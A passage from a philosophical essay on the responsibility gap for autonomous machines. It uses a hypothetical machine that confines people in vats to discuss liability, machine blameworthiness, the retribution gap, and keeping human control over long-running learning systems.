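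Compensation works only if the owner can pay. At a hypothetical rate of $50,000 for each lost year, a million people who lost ten years each would be owed $500 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company. List proposes that applicants for a licence to use such a machine might first have to show sufficient assets, guarantees or insurance. If the machine could confine a whole population, perhaps no applicant could offer enough, and that would be a good reason to refuse the licence.

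Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A minister could accept it for the life-protecting machine when the government switched it on. The woman would then know whom to approach, and a minister who expected to lose her job if the machine went wrong would probably read the test results more carefully.

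But the minister's signature cannot make it true that she did something wrong. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence, a court would refuse, because he is the one who deserves it. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* warns that accepting liability in advance may have only a limited effect even where people just want answers. The minister may know no more than the woman does about why the machine chose vats. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, similarly argues that agreements to transfer liability from machines to people plausibly fill a gap only if there is already an independent justification for holding those people responsible.

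### Whether the machine could be responsible

The argument for a gap also assumes that the machine itself cannot deserve blame. List questions this by comparing machines with companies. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. If the company itself could be responsible, as well as the people who worked for it, this shortfall in responsibility might disappear.

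List warns against calling something responsible just because that would be convenient. Nobody blames a hurricane, however much damage it does. He thinks an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to its judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make these judgements, or can reasonably get it.
- It has enough control to choose between its options.

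He thinks some companies meet them with the help of ethics committees and procedures for acting on the committees' decisions. He sees no reason in principle why electronics could not do the same job.

The government's machine had control, and it had the necessary information because it ran the shelters. It is much less clear whether it could respond to moral reasons, since a machine that can explain why something is wrong may do it anyway. Humans also do things they know are wrong, and we blame them because we think they could have acted on what they knew. To blame the machine, we would need evidence that it could have acted on what it knew too, for example that it had changed other plans when someone objected on moral grounds.

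The comparison with companies also raises a problem for Sparrow. A company cannot suffer, so if it can deserve punishment, suffering isn't necessary and a machine might deserve punishment too. He could answer that a fine counts as punishment because it hurts shareholders and embarrasses managers. Fining a company with no people in it would only move money between accounts, and a machine is like that company. List himself points out that machines can operate with little or no human involvement, while companies act only through their members. This difference makes it easier to see a machine as an agent distinct from its makers, but it also makes it less clear what punishing the machine would achieve.

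Machines that could suffer would create a different problem. Sparrow observes that robots fit for punishment would have the moral status of persons, so sending them into battle in place of humans would no longer spare lives. Similarly, a machine that could suffer for its crimes might also suffer in its work, and its builders would have to justify putting it in charge of the vats for 100,000 years.

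Treating the machine as responsible could also let its makers off too lightly. List doesn't want anyone to escape punishment by saying that "the algorithm did it", so he would allow autonomous machines to make high-stakes decisions only if the machines, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* considers the demand for moral machines too onerous, because they would be hard to build and there are other ways to check a machine's quality. For the vats, though, a demanding rule seems reasonable, because some people would die if a useful machine were delayed for a few years, but a bad one could take more than a million lives.

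### The wish to punish someone

Suppose the engineers have explained themselves, the insurer has paid, and the woman can walk again. She may still want someone to suffer for what happened. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this wish will often go unsatisfied as robots spread. People who are harmed look for someone who deserves punishment, but more and more of the harm will be caused by robots, which are not fit for blame. He thinks this *retribution gap* is much harder to close than gaps in liability. Someone who did nothing wrong can pay for the woman's treatment but can't deserve to be punished for her injury.

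The danger is that people will punish someone anyway. The experiments on blame described earlier suggest that people could direct their anger at either the machine or a human working with it. The woman's neighbours might smash the machine, which would be disastrous for anyone still connected to it, or they might turn against the engineer who happened to be on duty that night.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions that make a retribution gap seem troubling are unreliable. If that is right, having nobody to punish is not a moral problem in itself. People already live with earthquakes, which kill without leaving anyone to punish, but machines differ from earthquakes in having manufacturers who might take more care next time. Even though the machine is not guilty, a government should still punish people who recklessly release dangerous machines, because punishment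 is a useful way to discourage carelessness. It can do this without pretending that those people chose the vats.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the starting point of this debate and describes responsibility as a dynamic, flexible process that can include new technological entities. Parents, for example, scold a small child who has hit his sister to teach him, even though they don't think he fully deserves it. Engineers could similarly correct the machine, retrain it and remove its control of the ambulances. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and offers reasons for punishing robots themselves.

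There may well be no responsibility gap if holding the machine responsible means correcting it and limiting its power. But if it means finding someone who deserves to suffer for the woman's ten lost years, flexible practices will not identify such a person. So Tigard and his opponents may disagree less about the woman's situation than about which of these she ought to want.

### Three machines, and sixty thousand years

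An executor follows a plan that people made, so those people are to blame for the vats in the ordinary way. An interpreter like the government's machine leaves more room for a gap in responsibility, and a decider leaves the most, because it had no instruction on the matter.

| Machine | Who could deserve blame for the vats | Who owes an explanation | What remains after 60,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
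| Executor | The people who planned them, if the plan was wrong | The same people | Their written reasons |
| Interpreter | Whoever gave it a careless instruction or too much power | Everyone who helped to build or install it | The instruction, and any record of how the machine applied it |
| Decider | Whoever released it carelessly, and perhaps the machine | Everyone who helped to build or release it | Whatever records the machine has kept |

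Time makes little difference to who is to blame for an executor's mistakes. If its builders fitted a timer when they could have fitted an air sensor, the mistake is still theirs 60,000 years later. Time matters more with a learning machine. Matthias observes that as the makers' influence over such a machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows. After 60,000 years, almost everything the machine does might depend on what it has learned since its makers died.

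But the makers knew how long it would run. If they left a learning machine in charge of people's bodies for that long, with nobody able to correct it, they deserve some blame, even if they could predict little about the result. They could have stopped it from learning, but then it might not cope with a new kind of fault in the pumps. It would be better to let it learn how to mend pumps but not revise the rules about whom it may connect and when it must release them.

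Compensation is harder to arrange. Matthias notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society bears the cost collectively, for example through taxes and insurance. This works well if one person in a thousand is hurt, but if everyone alive is in a vat, the taxpayers are the victims and would be compensating themselves. There would also be no company left to sue. A trust fund would be worthless to people leaving the vats, because there would be no banks. They would need food, tools, shelter and someone to teach them to walk.

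The machine may then be the only thing that can provide any of this, and it doesn't need to be a responsible agent to do so. Its makers should therefore program it to help the people it releases and to keep growing fresh seed, since no stored seed would last that long.

The inhabitants could also close much of the gap. If they know about the machine, can read its program and can change it through the keyholder they elect, they have what List calls an authorizing role, like that of an owner or a regulator. Each generation that leaves a bad rule in place would then have to answer to the next. None of this applies if they cannot reach the controls. A woman who discovered in the year 60,000 that the air had been clean for centuries could rightly blame the makers for leaving nobody in charge, but she could complain only to the machine.
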